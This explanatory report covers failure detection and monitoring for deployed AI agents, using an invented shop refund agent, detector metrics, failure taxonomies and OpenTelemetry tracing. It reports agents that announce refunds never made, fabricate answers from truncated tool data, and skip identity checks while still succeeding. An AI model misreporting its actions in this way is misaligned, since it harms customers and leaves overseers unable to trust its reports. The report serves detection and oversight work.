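# Failure detection and monitoring in deployed AI agent systems

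## What is being monitored, and why ordinary alarms miss it

Monitoring an AI agent means measuring how it performs while people rely on it, so that someone notices when it goes wrong. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. Organisations use agents to answer customers, change records and write code. Engineers have monitored ordinary software for decades and are good at catching crashes, timeouts and overloaded machines. But agents often fail while the systems around them work normally, and then end the conversation with a fluent account of something that did not happen. A run that misses its goal without a crash, error code or other alarm is called a silent failure.

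### How an agent works

NIST (2026), the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. A language model by itself only produces text. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* explains that scaffolding enables the model to take other actions.

The operator writes instructions covering the agent's purpose, the rules it must follow and how to use each tool. When a request arrives, the scaffolding sends it to the model along with these instructions. The model produces either a message or a tool call, which is written in a fixed format. The scaffolding runs any tool call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer, hands the case to a person or reaches a step limit.

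A step is one model output or tool call. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final answer or hand-off, and a trace is the stored, step-by-step record of a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". Because model outputs vary, two runs on an identical request may take different steps. The agent is the model and the scaffolding working together, so a change to either can break it.

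The model can observe the world only through the text in this loop. Its only evidence that money has moved is what the payment tool returned.

### A refund that never happens

This report's running example is an invented refund agent at an online shop, with illustrative figures. The agent completes 100,000 runs a month, and 2% of them, or 2,000, fail silently.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the kettle cost $40 and was delivered nine days ago. It then checks the shop's policy, which allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days. It calls the payment tool with the order number and the amount, and the tool returns a refund number with the status "completed". The agent tells the customer that $40 is on its way and will arrive within five working days.

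Suppose instead that the payment provider changed a default setting the night before the kettle customer wrote. A refund call now returns only a preview, and a second call must confirm the refund before any money moves. The order lookup and policy check still work as they should. The payment service answers the refund call with HTTP code 200, the standard signal of success, and the reply contains an order number and the right amount. The model produces the same closing message as before. But the customer has not received the refund, and will either notice in a week or so or forget about it.

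*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures (2026)* calls what the payment service did a "silent API failure", meaning a response from a software interface that looks successful but does not answer the agent's request.

The shop's existing alarms would probably miss the failed refund run. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, recommends watching four "golden signals" above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the system is). In the refund run, latency and traffic are normal, no server is near capacity and the error count is zero. The chapter, written long before AI agents existed, already describes this gap. It counts a success code with the wrong content as an implicit error and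 warns that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Agents make such errors harder to notice because the user reads the agent's confident account instead of seeing the wrong content directly, as they would on an ordinary web page.

Tests with known correct outcomes show how common that is. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents built on eight model families. A program had compared the final state of the database in each run with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this check. In 616 of those, or 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action. In one example, the agent announces a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. Such claims appeared in close to half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3%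 in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani offers that contrast as a hypothesis because only 15 of the cases came from telecom. The 6% figure also does not carry over to any particular shop, because its customers' requests may be easier or harder than the benchmark's.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines why agents carry on after a bad tool result. The study gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks on a real file system with real databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault into the tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents ended with a confident wrong answer in 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. The type of fault explained more of the variation than the model did. When a tool denied access, agents admitted that they could not finish in 78% of runs and fabricated an answer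 in 15%. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, they fabricated an answer in 38% of runs. One agent received only half of the rows it needed and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for what happens when an agent accepts damaged data as soon as it receives it and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where a fault had degraded the data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The exact rates are specific to the four models tested, but truncated data was the worst fault for all four, which suggests that the pattern is fairly general. Alarms based on error codes catch the faults that agents tend to report anyway, but miss the ones that lead to invented answers, because those calls appear to have succeeded.

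Evidence from live operation is thinner. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and operates. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of pieces of code) and 827 further checks, and these kept passing through most of the incidents, which lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page in place of the day's news signals. The model turned it into an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine digest. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. However, Wu included only incidents that had already got past the automatic checks for a while, so this figure doesn't show how many failures those checks stopped, and it comes from a single system with a single operator. Still, the incidents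 give good reason to doubt that a system is working just because its checks pass.

### Monitoring, evaluation and observability

People in the field use these three words loosely, and the differences matter for deciding what to build.

Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in real use. Google defines it narrowly, as collecting and displaying real-time quantitative data such as error counts and processing times. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) defines it more broadly, as any type of measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation.

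Evaluation means grading an agent's work against a standard. Anthropic writes mainly about evaluation during development, before real users are involved, but a team can also monitor an agent by grading its live runs. The standard can apply to what the agent says or to the result of its work. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. An end-state check tests what the run left behind rather than what the agent said. For a refund agent, Anthropic sketches a check that looks for a refund record with the status "processed".

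Observability is the ability to work out from records why something happened. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting such records, and its *Observability primer* describes observability as being able to ask questions about a system from the outside, including questions nobody anticipated. This depends on the application emitting the right records.

In the shop, monitoring would show that since Tuesday the agent has promised more refunds than the payment provider has made. Evaluation would mark the kettle run as failed. Observability would let an engineer open the trace of that run and find a preview where there should be a confirmation. With monitoring alone, the shop would know it had a problem but have no way to trace it.

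### What there is to monitor

Refunds that never arrive are one concern among many. Rao and colleagues make the most systematic attempt to sort these concerns, dividing monitoring into six categories. The table lists their questions, with examples that apply them to the refund agent.

| Category | Question | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of promised refunds that appear in the payment records |
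| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and error codes of the payment tool |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Share of customers who write again because they did not understand the decision |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Complaints with hidden instructions to pay out more than the order was worth |
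| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Refunds that miss a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Lower refund rates, across many shops, for customers who write poor English |

The kettle run is a functionality failure. The alarms that missed it belong to the operational row, as do most of the tools inherited from software engineering.

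Rao and colleagues built the categories from documents and conversation. They began with 23 papers and drafted a taxonomy, partly with the help of three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for staff of federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. Meanwhile the reading list grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into the categories, which they revised as participants commented. (The attendance figures for the three workshops, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216, although the text gives a total of over 250.)

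The publication is therefore a good guide to what practitioners worry about but not to how often anything goes wrong, since it includes no measurements of deployed systems. Its literature search also ended in June 2025, a year or more before the studies of silent failure described above. The publication acknowledges that its categories overlap and presents its list of obstacles as its main contribution. The list includes cost, organisational incentives and a shortage of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which outputs were correct. Participants seemed more troubled by how to measure functionality than by which aspects of it to measure.

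### How good is a detector?

A detector is anything that flags runs as probable failures, whether a line of code, a statistical model or another language model. Four measures describe how well it works, and three of them can be calculated directly from a table of counts. Suppose the shop runs a detector over a month of refund runs. The figures are again illustrative, and for simplicity every run that did not fail silently counts as good.

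| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed silently | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Good | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of failures that the detector flags, here 1,600 of 2,000 (80%). Specificity is the share of good runs it leaves unflagged, here 93,100 of 98,000 (95%). The remaining 4,900 good runs are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really failed, here 1,600 of 6,500 (about 25%).

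So a detector that sounds impressive on the first two measures is wrong three times out of four when it raises a flag. The reason is the rarity of failures, as the formula for precision makes plain:

precision = (recall × failure rate) ÷ [recall × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)]

When only 2% of runs fail, the second term in the denominator, the false alarms, dominates. Raising recall from 80% to 100% would lift precision only to 29%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the false alarms to 980 and lift precision to 62%. Accuracy, the share of all runs that the detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here because this detector scores 94.7%, while one that never flagged anything would score 98%.

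Recall is hard to measure in practice because the shop must know about the 400 failures that the detector missed, which are scattered among 93,500 unflagged runs. A reviewer picking those runs at random would read more than 230, on average, for each missed failure.

The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to detectors that give each run a score instead of a yes or no. The operator flags every run above a chosen threshold, and reducing the threshold raises recall but lowers specificity. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random failed run above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data.

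AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but easy to misread as a forecast of how well they will perform in daily use. When Advani set the classifier to flag 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims of success with a precision of 50%, so about 7% of the runs in the test contained such a claim. If the same detector kept its recall and specificity at the refund agent's illustrative rate of 2%, its precision would fall to a little over 21%, and the shop's reviewers would open nearly five flagged runs for every real failure they found.

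## Deciding what counts as a failure

Counting 2,000 silent failures a month requires a way to tell a failed run from a good one. "Handle refunds well" is too vague a standard, because two reviewers could disagree about the same conversation and a program could not apply it at all. The operator has to replace it with conditions that a person or a program can check against a record.

### From an aim to conditions

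Four kinds of condition cover most of what the shop cares about. The amounts and limits in the table are illustrative.

| Kind | Condition for the refund agent | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Required end state | If the order qualifies, the payment records show exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the original card, within an hour. If it does not qualify, they show none. | Payment records, order data, policy |
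| Forbidden actions | Opening an order before confirming who is asking; stating a rule that is not in the policy; reporting an action that did not happen | Trace |
| Limits on cost and time | At most 20 steps, three minutes and $0.30 of model use | Trace, model bills |
| Cases for a person | Refunds over $200, suspected fraud, contradictory records, or a customer who asks for a person | Order data, conversation |

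The wording of the end state determines which runs count as failures. Under "exactly one refund", the kettle run fails because it ended with no refund, and a run that issues two refunds fails as well. Without the sentence about orders that do not qualify, every correct refusal would look like a missing refund.

A run passes only if it meets every condition, but the shop should store the result for each condition separately, because a run that fails only on speed needs a different repair from one that pays the wrong customer.

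### Hard cases

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, when the policy allows 30. The agent refuses and explains why, and the customer rates it one star out of five. The run still met its success conditions, which the rating doesn't measure.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an agent that took the standardised ones. In the chats that suited the agent, customers' ratings fell substantially, but the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days barely changed. Whether the agent appeared to have made service worse would therefore depend on which measure the company used to define failure. Neither measure can serve as the definition,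 because customers rated only 17% of all chats in the experiment and 43% of chats led to a repeat contact.

Customers' annoyance is still worth recording because it may point to a harsh policy or a clumsy explanation. A wrong refusal is more dangerous than a correct one that annoys the customer. It leaves the same payment record as a correct refusal, and a customer who believes the agent may never complain. The only way to detect it is to compare the agent's decision with the delivery date and the policy.

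In another case, the agent refunds the right $40 to the right card but never confirms who is asking. The end state is perfect, yet on another day the same shortcut would show a stranger somebody else's order. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a "corrupt success". They ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers, and used GPT-5 to grade the transcripts. Four of the questions suit almost any agent:

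- Did its actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did its claims about its own actions match its tool calls?
- Did the data it reported match what the tools had returned?

Two more tests checked whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Of the runs the benchmark counted as successes, between 27% and 78% failed at least one of the six tests, depending on the model and domain. Before this grading, the best model completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but afterwards no model got above 24% in either domain.

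Those percentages are shaky because the grader was a language model, one of the three agents ran on the same model as the grader, and the researchers found tasks with contradictory rules when they read 131 cases by hand. But even the low end of the range is too high for a shop to ignore. Cao and colleagues' remedy of disqualifying any run that includes a forbidden action, however good its result, also seems right for payments.

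A hand-off to a human is harder to classify because it looks safe. An agent that passes a simple $40 claim to an employee has harmed nobody, but it has used up labour that the shop bought it to save. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into small programs, checks whether the case warranted a person and whether the agent connected the customer with one. The run passes if the two answers match. Giving the customer a phone number or a link to a general help page does not count as connecting them. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) also keeps "appropriately transferred" and "appropriately out of scope" separate from success, partial success and failure, so a justified hand-off does not lower the agent's score.

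When is a hand-off warranted? *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a trade between the cost of a wrong action and the cost of human labour. If the agent's decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting on it costs *p* times the cost of an error on average, so the agent should hand off when

*p* > cost of human labour ÷ cost of an error

If an employee's time costs $4 per case and a wrong decision costs $40, the threshold is 10% (these figures are also illustrative). Applying the threshold is difficult because the agent has to know *p*. The study found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, so an instruction such as "hand off when unsure" could lead to far more or far fewer hand-offs when the model changes. Conditions based on facts, such as the amount or a missing record, are more stable.

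The failure condition should also specify when a hand-off must happen. When human workers at Alibaba took over chats because the agent had reached the limits of its ability, they preserved service quality. They did less well when an algorithm called them in after the customer had become frustrated, and they sent fewer messages in those chats. The experiment did not randomise the reason for the hand-off, and angry customers are harder to satisfy, but it makes sense to require a hand-off as soon as the facts justify one.

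### MAST: failures that a trace can reveal

Once the shop knows that a run failed, it needs to name the kind of failure so that it can count similar cases together. The best-known list of failure types is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators studied traces from seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They started without a fixed list and refined their labels as they read, ending with 14 failure modes in three groups.

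| Group | Modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
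| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

System design accounts for just over 40% of the failures, misalignment between agents for about a third, and verification for the rest. Later revisions enlarged the collection, and Wu cites more than 1,600 annotated traces and a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between annotators (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

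Most of the failure modes also apply to an agent working alone. The kettle run would count as incomplete verification, because the agent announced a refund without confirming that one existed.

A mode on the list does not always mean that the run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' traces and, with one model, found repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. An alarm for repeated steps would therefore go off in more than half of that model's successful runs. Incorrect checking was a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. People also agree less on the labels than the kappa of 0.88 suggests. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators practised together and then chose a main category from only four, all derived from MAST, and their kappa was 0.62. Small movements in a monthly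 chart of failure types may just reflect a change of annotator.

The MAST team has since questioned the idea of a fixed list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which uses language models to read a system's traces and propose named failures specific to that system, its roles and its subject matter. The list goes into use only after four model annotators apply it consistently to traces they have not seen. Lists for six domains had little in common, with an average overlap of 0.14, where 1 means identical.

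AdaMAST's gain over MAST can be small. On about 50 software repairs, a coding agent solved 70% with AdaMAST's feedback and 68% with MAST's. The shop could reasonably start with MAST's 14 failure modes and add its own as it finds them, such as counting the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date.

### Teams of agents check less

MAST's verification group matters more when several agents share a task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both.

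With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. A model judge read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the lead to 4 points.

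Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The sepsis results fit that explanation well, but the study only observed the checking behaviour rather than assigning it, so it can't prove that less checking caused the gap. A second task, a news recommender, supports the explanation much less. Teams also did worse there, by 3 to 17 points, but the same behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, which was not statistically significant.

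Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole product and free to change any part of it. All five models were Claude models, and the problem may vary between developers. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) asked models to review the work of sixteen teammates for misconduct. Argon, a Google model, gave a false all-clear in 6% of runs, while OpenAI's Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time.

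If the shop split its agent into separate agents for orders, policy and payments, each could do its part correctly and the customer could still get nothing. The required end state should therefore apply to the whole run, and one agent or person should be responsible for confirming it.

The customer may also send an agent. MAST does not cover this case because its agents share a goal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, and derived 20 further failure modes. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The researchers separately score what changed in the environment, whether the final product was correct and how each agent behaved. Separate scores matter in a negotiation, where the two sides can record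 a valid settlement even though the shop's agent revealed its confidential limit to reach it.

### Wu's five mechanisms: failures around the agent

A taxonomy built from traces can't include a job that never ran, because it left no trace. Wu instead worked from 22 incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. These were all the incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that the automatic checks missed for a while and that led to a completed postmortem, a written analysis of what went wrong.

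Each postmortem had to trace the chain of causes and name a trigger, an amplifier that spread the fault, and a concealer that hid it. Wu first sorted the incidents by where they happened, but the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Wu then sorted them by mechanism instead, which produced five classes.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the environment | 1 | A command missing from macOS made a protective script report every tool as unavailable |
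| B. Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Successive layers of software stripped an error of its cause, leaving only "Bad Gateway" |
| D. Chained fabrication | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| E. Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

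The invented crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, belongs to class D. A nightly job asked a language model to extract signals from about 290 notes and then to analyze what connected them. One malformed character in a web page cut a request short, and the server returned error 400. The job's logging function wrote that error to the same channel as its results, so the next stage stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were news. The model received a batch of these error messages and was asked to find their common theme, and trouble at a platform was the most likely story to connect them. The most important repair was a three-character code change that sent log messages to a different channel.

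Wu calls a failure "fail-plausible" when the system turns an internal error into output that is fluent and fits the context but is false. The user gets no warning, as with an ordinary silent failure, and also gets false evidence that nothing went wrong.

The shortest silence lasted 13 hours. The agent saved notes under a filename that the system reserved for a control signal, and from then on the system removed all the text from every reply. The longest lasted 60 days. macOS blocked both the backups to an external drive and the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded the tools' empty output as normal. Wu concludes that the length of a silence depends on how far the fault is from anything that observes it, and has little to do with how complicated the code is.

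A human reader noticed about 70% of the failures. Some of the clues were in the text, such as a digest that seemed shallow, but others were absences, such as an analysis that never arrived. Wu (2026) tried to automate this reader in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* and found that 16 of 24 incidents had left no text for it to examine, which the absences may explain.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's audits, its regular automatic checks of its own rules, could have prevented or flagged them. The audits would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases they missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. By Wu's assessment, the checks added afterwards would block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. The shop should likewise expect its own conditions to catch known failures reliably and new kinds rarely, so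 reviewers need an "other" category, and somebody has to read the cases put in it.

All the incidents come from a single system. Wu classified them with Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the postmortems, and no independent annotator checked their work. Only failures with finished postmortems were included, so any failure still undetected in June 2026 is missing, and the longest time a failure went undetected may be well over 60 days. The five mechanisms could plausibly occur in other systems, since engineers have long seen most of them in ordinary software, but their proportions could be quite different in a shop.

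The two taxonomies complement each other in the kettle run. MAST labels the agent's mistake, announcing a refund without checking. Wu's scheme points to the cause outside the agent, a class B assumption that a refund call moves money. Fixing only the agent would leave the shop's other programs exposed to the same change at the payment provider.

### Ranking failures

The shop can't work on everything at once. Engineers in older industries often score each type of failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection and multiply the scores, a method called failure mode and effects analysis. The product is crude, because a severity of 10 need not be twice as bad as a 5. Rough estimates in real units are easier to argue about:

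damage before anyone notices = cases per month × harm per case × months unnoticed

In Wu's data, noticing a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, which supports giving time so much weight. The table, whose figures are all illustrative, splits the refund agent's 2,000 monthly silent failures into five types.

| Failure | Cases per month | Harm per case | Time unnoticed | Damage |
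|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible customer refused | 450 | $60 | 2 months | $54,000 |
| Correct refund without an identity check | 60 | $200 | 3 months | $36,000 |
| Refund promised but not made | 900 | $50 | 10 days | $15,000 |
| Refund paid twice | 90 | $40 | 1 month | $3,600 |
| Unnecessary hand-off | 500 | $4 | 3 days | $200 |

Missing refunds are the most common failure and do the most harm, at $45,000 a month. They still rank third because customers ask where their money is, whereas a customer who has accepted a wrongful refusal has no reason to write again. The order of the top two is less certain. Skipped identity checks are the least common failure, but they would overtake wrongful refusals if they cost more than $300 each on average.

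The harm column has to include harm to customers. The shop saves $40 when the agent wrongly withholds that amount from a customer, so a ranking based only on the shop's losses would put wrongful refusals near the bottom. Averages also work badly for rare disasters. An agent that might publish customers' card details should have an absolute rule against doing so, however low the estimated frequency.

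To estimate how long a fault goes unnoticed, the shop can average the number of days between the start of each past fault and its discovery. This will tend to underestimate the true figure, because the average leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.

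## Recording what the agent does

Several of the refund agent's failure conditions concern what happens during a run, such as whether the agent confirmed who was asking before opening an order. The payment records don't show this, so the shop needs a trace. It has to decide in advance what the trace will contain, because it can't record a run after the run has ended.

### How tracing works

Tracing software records a run as nested spans. Each span covers one operation and has a name, a start time, an end time and fields that describe what happened. The span for the whole run contains a span for each model call and tool call, and the payment tool's span contains another for the request it sends to the payment provider.

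Every span carries the ID of its trace, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span that contains it. When the agent's program calls another service, it puts the trace ID and the current span's ID in the request header. The other service creates its own spans under that parent and sends them to the same store, where software reassembles the tree. Sub-agents' spans join the tree the same way, whether the sub-agents run inside the same program or on another server. If a service ignores the header, it starts a new trace, and the shop's record of the run is split into two unconnected traces.

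*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that the span for a model call should cover any automatic retries. Otherwise, a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call. For a payment tool, the shop should also give each attempt its own span, because a retry can pay a customer twice.

### The failed refund as a trace

The table shows the kettle run as a trace, with illustrative timings. All nine spans share one trace ID.

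| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds | Error | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Run the refund agent | 7.4 | none | Kettle arrived broken, customer wants a refund |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | 1.6 | none | Requests the order |
| 3 | 1 | Tool: look up order | 0.2 | none | $40, delivered nine days ago |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | 1.4 | none | Requests the policy |
| 5 | 1 | Tool: check policy | 0.1 | none | Damaged goods: refund within 30 days |
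| 6 | 1 | Model call | 1.5 | none | Requests a $40 refund |
| 7 | 1 | Tool: issue refund | 0.4 | none | Order number, $40, **status "preview"** |
| 8 | 7 | Request to payment provider | 0.3 | none (code 200) | |
| 9 | 1 | Model call | 2.1 | none | Tells the customer that $40 is on its way |

The failure is visible in the result of span 7, where a working refund would have a refund number and the status "completed". Every other column looks healthy. Without the content column, the only clue is that the trace has one payment call, when a refund has needed two since the provider's change. Only an engineer who knew about the change would think to count the calls.

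Many tracing tools don't record the content of messages and tool calls unless someone turns that on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that tools should not capture instructions, messages or model outputs by default, and it makes the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in. There are good reasons for this, chiefly privacy and storage. But a team that accepts the defaults will have a record of each run without the content it may need to diagnose a failure.

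### What each record needs

The table lists the fields that the refund agent's traces should contain and whether the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's conventions provided for them.

| Field | Use | In the conventions? |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Shows when a supplier has substituted a different version | Yes |
| Version of the agent and its prompt | Connects a rise in failures with a change the shop made | Agent version only |
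| Tool arguments and results | Show what the agent asked for and what it got | Yes, but opt-in |
| Tokens | Show how much text each model call used | Yes |
| Cost | Tests the limit of $0.30 a run | No |
| Error type | Separates a timeout from a refusal | Yes |
| Approvals | Show who approved a refund over $200, when, and what that person saw | No |
| End state | Shows whether the refund exists | No |

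A shop can add the missing fields and name them itself. It needs to record the end state separately because it checks the payment records up to an hour after the run's last span closes. The check should store its result under the run's trace ID, so that an engineer who opens the trace sees both what the agent promised and what the customer received.

Cost can be calculated from token counts, but suppliers count tokens differently. Suppose a model call sends 50,000 tokens, of which the supplier already holds 48,000 in a cache from earlier calls. Holloran explains that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out of its main count and lists them separately. OpenAI would report this call as 50,000 tokens and Anthropic as 2,000. The conventions specify the full total, with cached tokens also listed separately, so somebody has to convert Anthropic's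 figures before charting them. Holloran also advises keeping prices out of the trace and applying them afterwards, because prices change.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry publishes standard names for these fields so that a company can change its monitoring supplier without rewriting its agent. Its conventions define separate kinds of span for model calls and tool calls. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for invoking an agent, with fields for the agent's name, ID and version, and a conversation ID that links runs in the same conversation.

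The conventions are usable but unfinished. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, recounts that a working group formed in early 2024 after several tool makers had invented their own field names. The group's first versions barely covered tools or agents. Groves regards version 1.37, from mid-2025, as the first that could describe a modern agent. The database company Greptime (2026) lists later additions, including an event for evaluation results in version 1.38. That event would be a natural place to store the result of an end-state check.

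Datadog (2026) reported that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August. According to Holloran, everything in the repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December, so field names can change.

Renamed fields can make tracing fail silently. If an agent's software writes a field under one name and the dashboard queries another, the dashboard shows zero and raises no error. A chart of tool errors would then show none even if tools were failing. Such mismatches are likely because, under the transition rules, existing tools should keep sending the older names until a user opts in to the newer ones. A company with several tools can easily have both in use.

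Groves compared more than a dozen of these tools in May 2026 and found that their support for the standard varied. Microsoft's Agent Framework, Pydantic AI and AWS Strands came close to the standard. Spring AI used the right names but sent numbers as text. OpenLIT recorded tool calls in the parent span instead of giving each its own, so spans 3, 5 and 7 in the kettle trace would not appear as separate rows. Langfuse and OpenInference came last because they converted standard fields into their own formats. Groves presents the ranking as personal, Datadog sells a product that competes with some of the tools in it, and several of the tools were already changing. The talk's advice to inspect the raw spans instead of trusting a claim of compatibility is safer to rely on than the ranking.

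Support also varies by programming language. In *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)*, Duggan (2026) describes Go and .NET as well supported and other languages as years behind. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work while engineers review it.

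A simple safeguard is to send a test refund through the system every day and check that its trace contains every field the shop relies on. The shop should also compare the number of traces with the number of requests in its customer service system. Wu's unscheduled job left no trace, and only a count from another system could have revealed the omission.

### How much text a trace takes up

An agent's context, the text that the model reads at each step, grows as the run goes on. Suppose a run has 25 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. If the tracing software stores the whole context at every step, it stores 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last:

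2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 2,000 × 325 = 650,000 tokens

If an agent takes 25 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its context, a log that stores only what each step added holds 25 × 2,000 = 50,000 tokens, or 0.2 MB at four bytes a token. A log that stores the full context at every step holds 650,000 tokens, or 2.6 MB. Over 100,000 runs a month, the totals are 20 GB and 260 GB (the figures are illustrative).

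The ratio between the two methods is (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 for a run of *n* steps, which is 13 here and 25.5 for 50 steps. Compression narrows the gap on disk because the text repeats, but many monitoring suppliers charge for the volume they receive.

Turning on OpenTelemetry's message fields pushes storage towards the larger figure, because the input field of each model call holds the chat history sent to the model. Storing only the additions takes much less space, but it doesn't show when scaffolding shortens or summarises old messages, as some does when the context gets long. If the scaffolding cut the policy out at step 18, someone reading the additions would wrongly conclude that the model could still read the policy at step 20. The shop can prevent this by recording every cut or summary as a separate step.

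### Everything or a sample

The refund agent's complete traces take up 20 GB a month, little enough to store in full. A company with a thousand times the traffic may have to keep only a sample, and how it chooses that sample determines which failures it can find.

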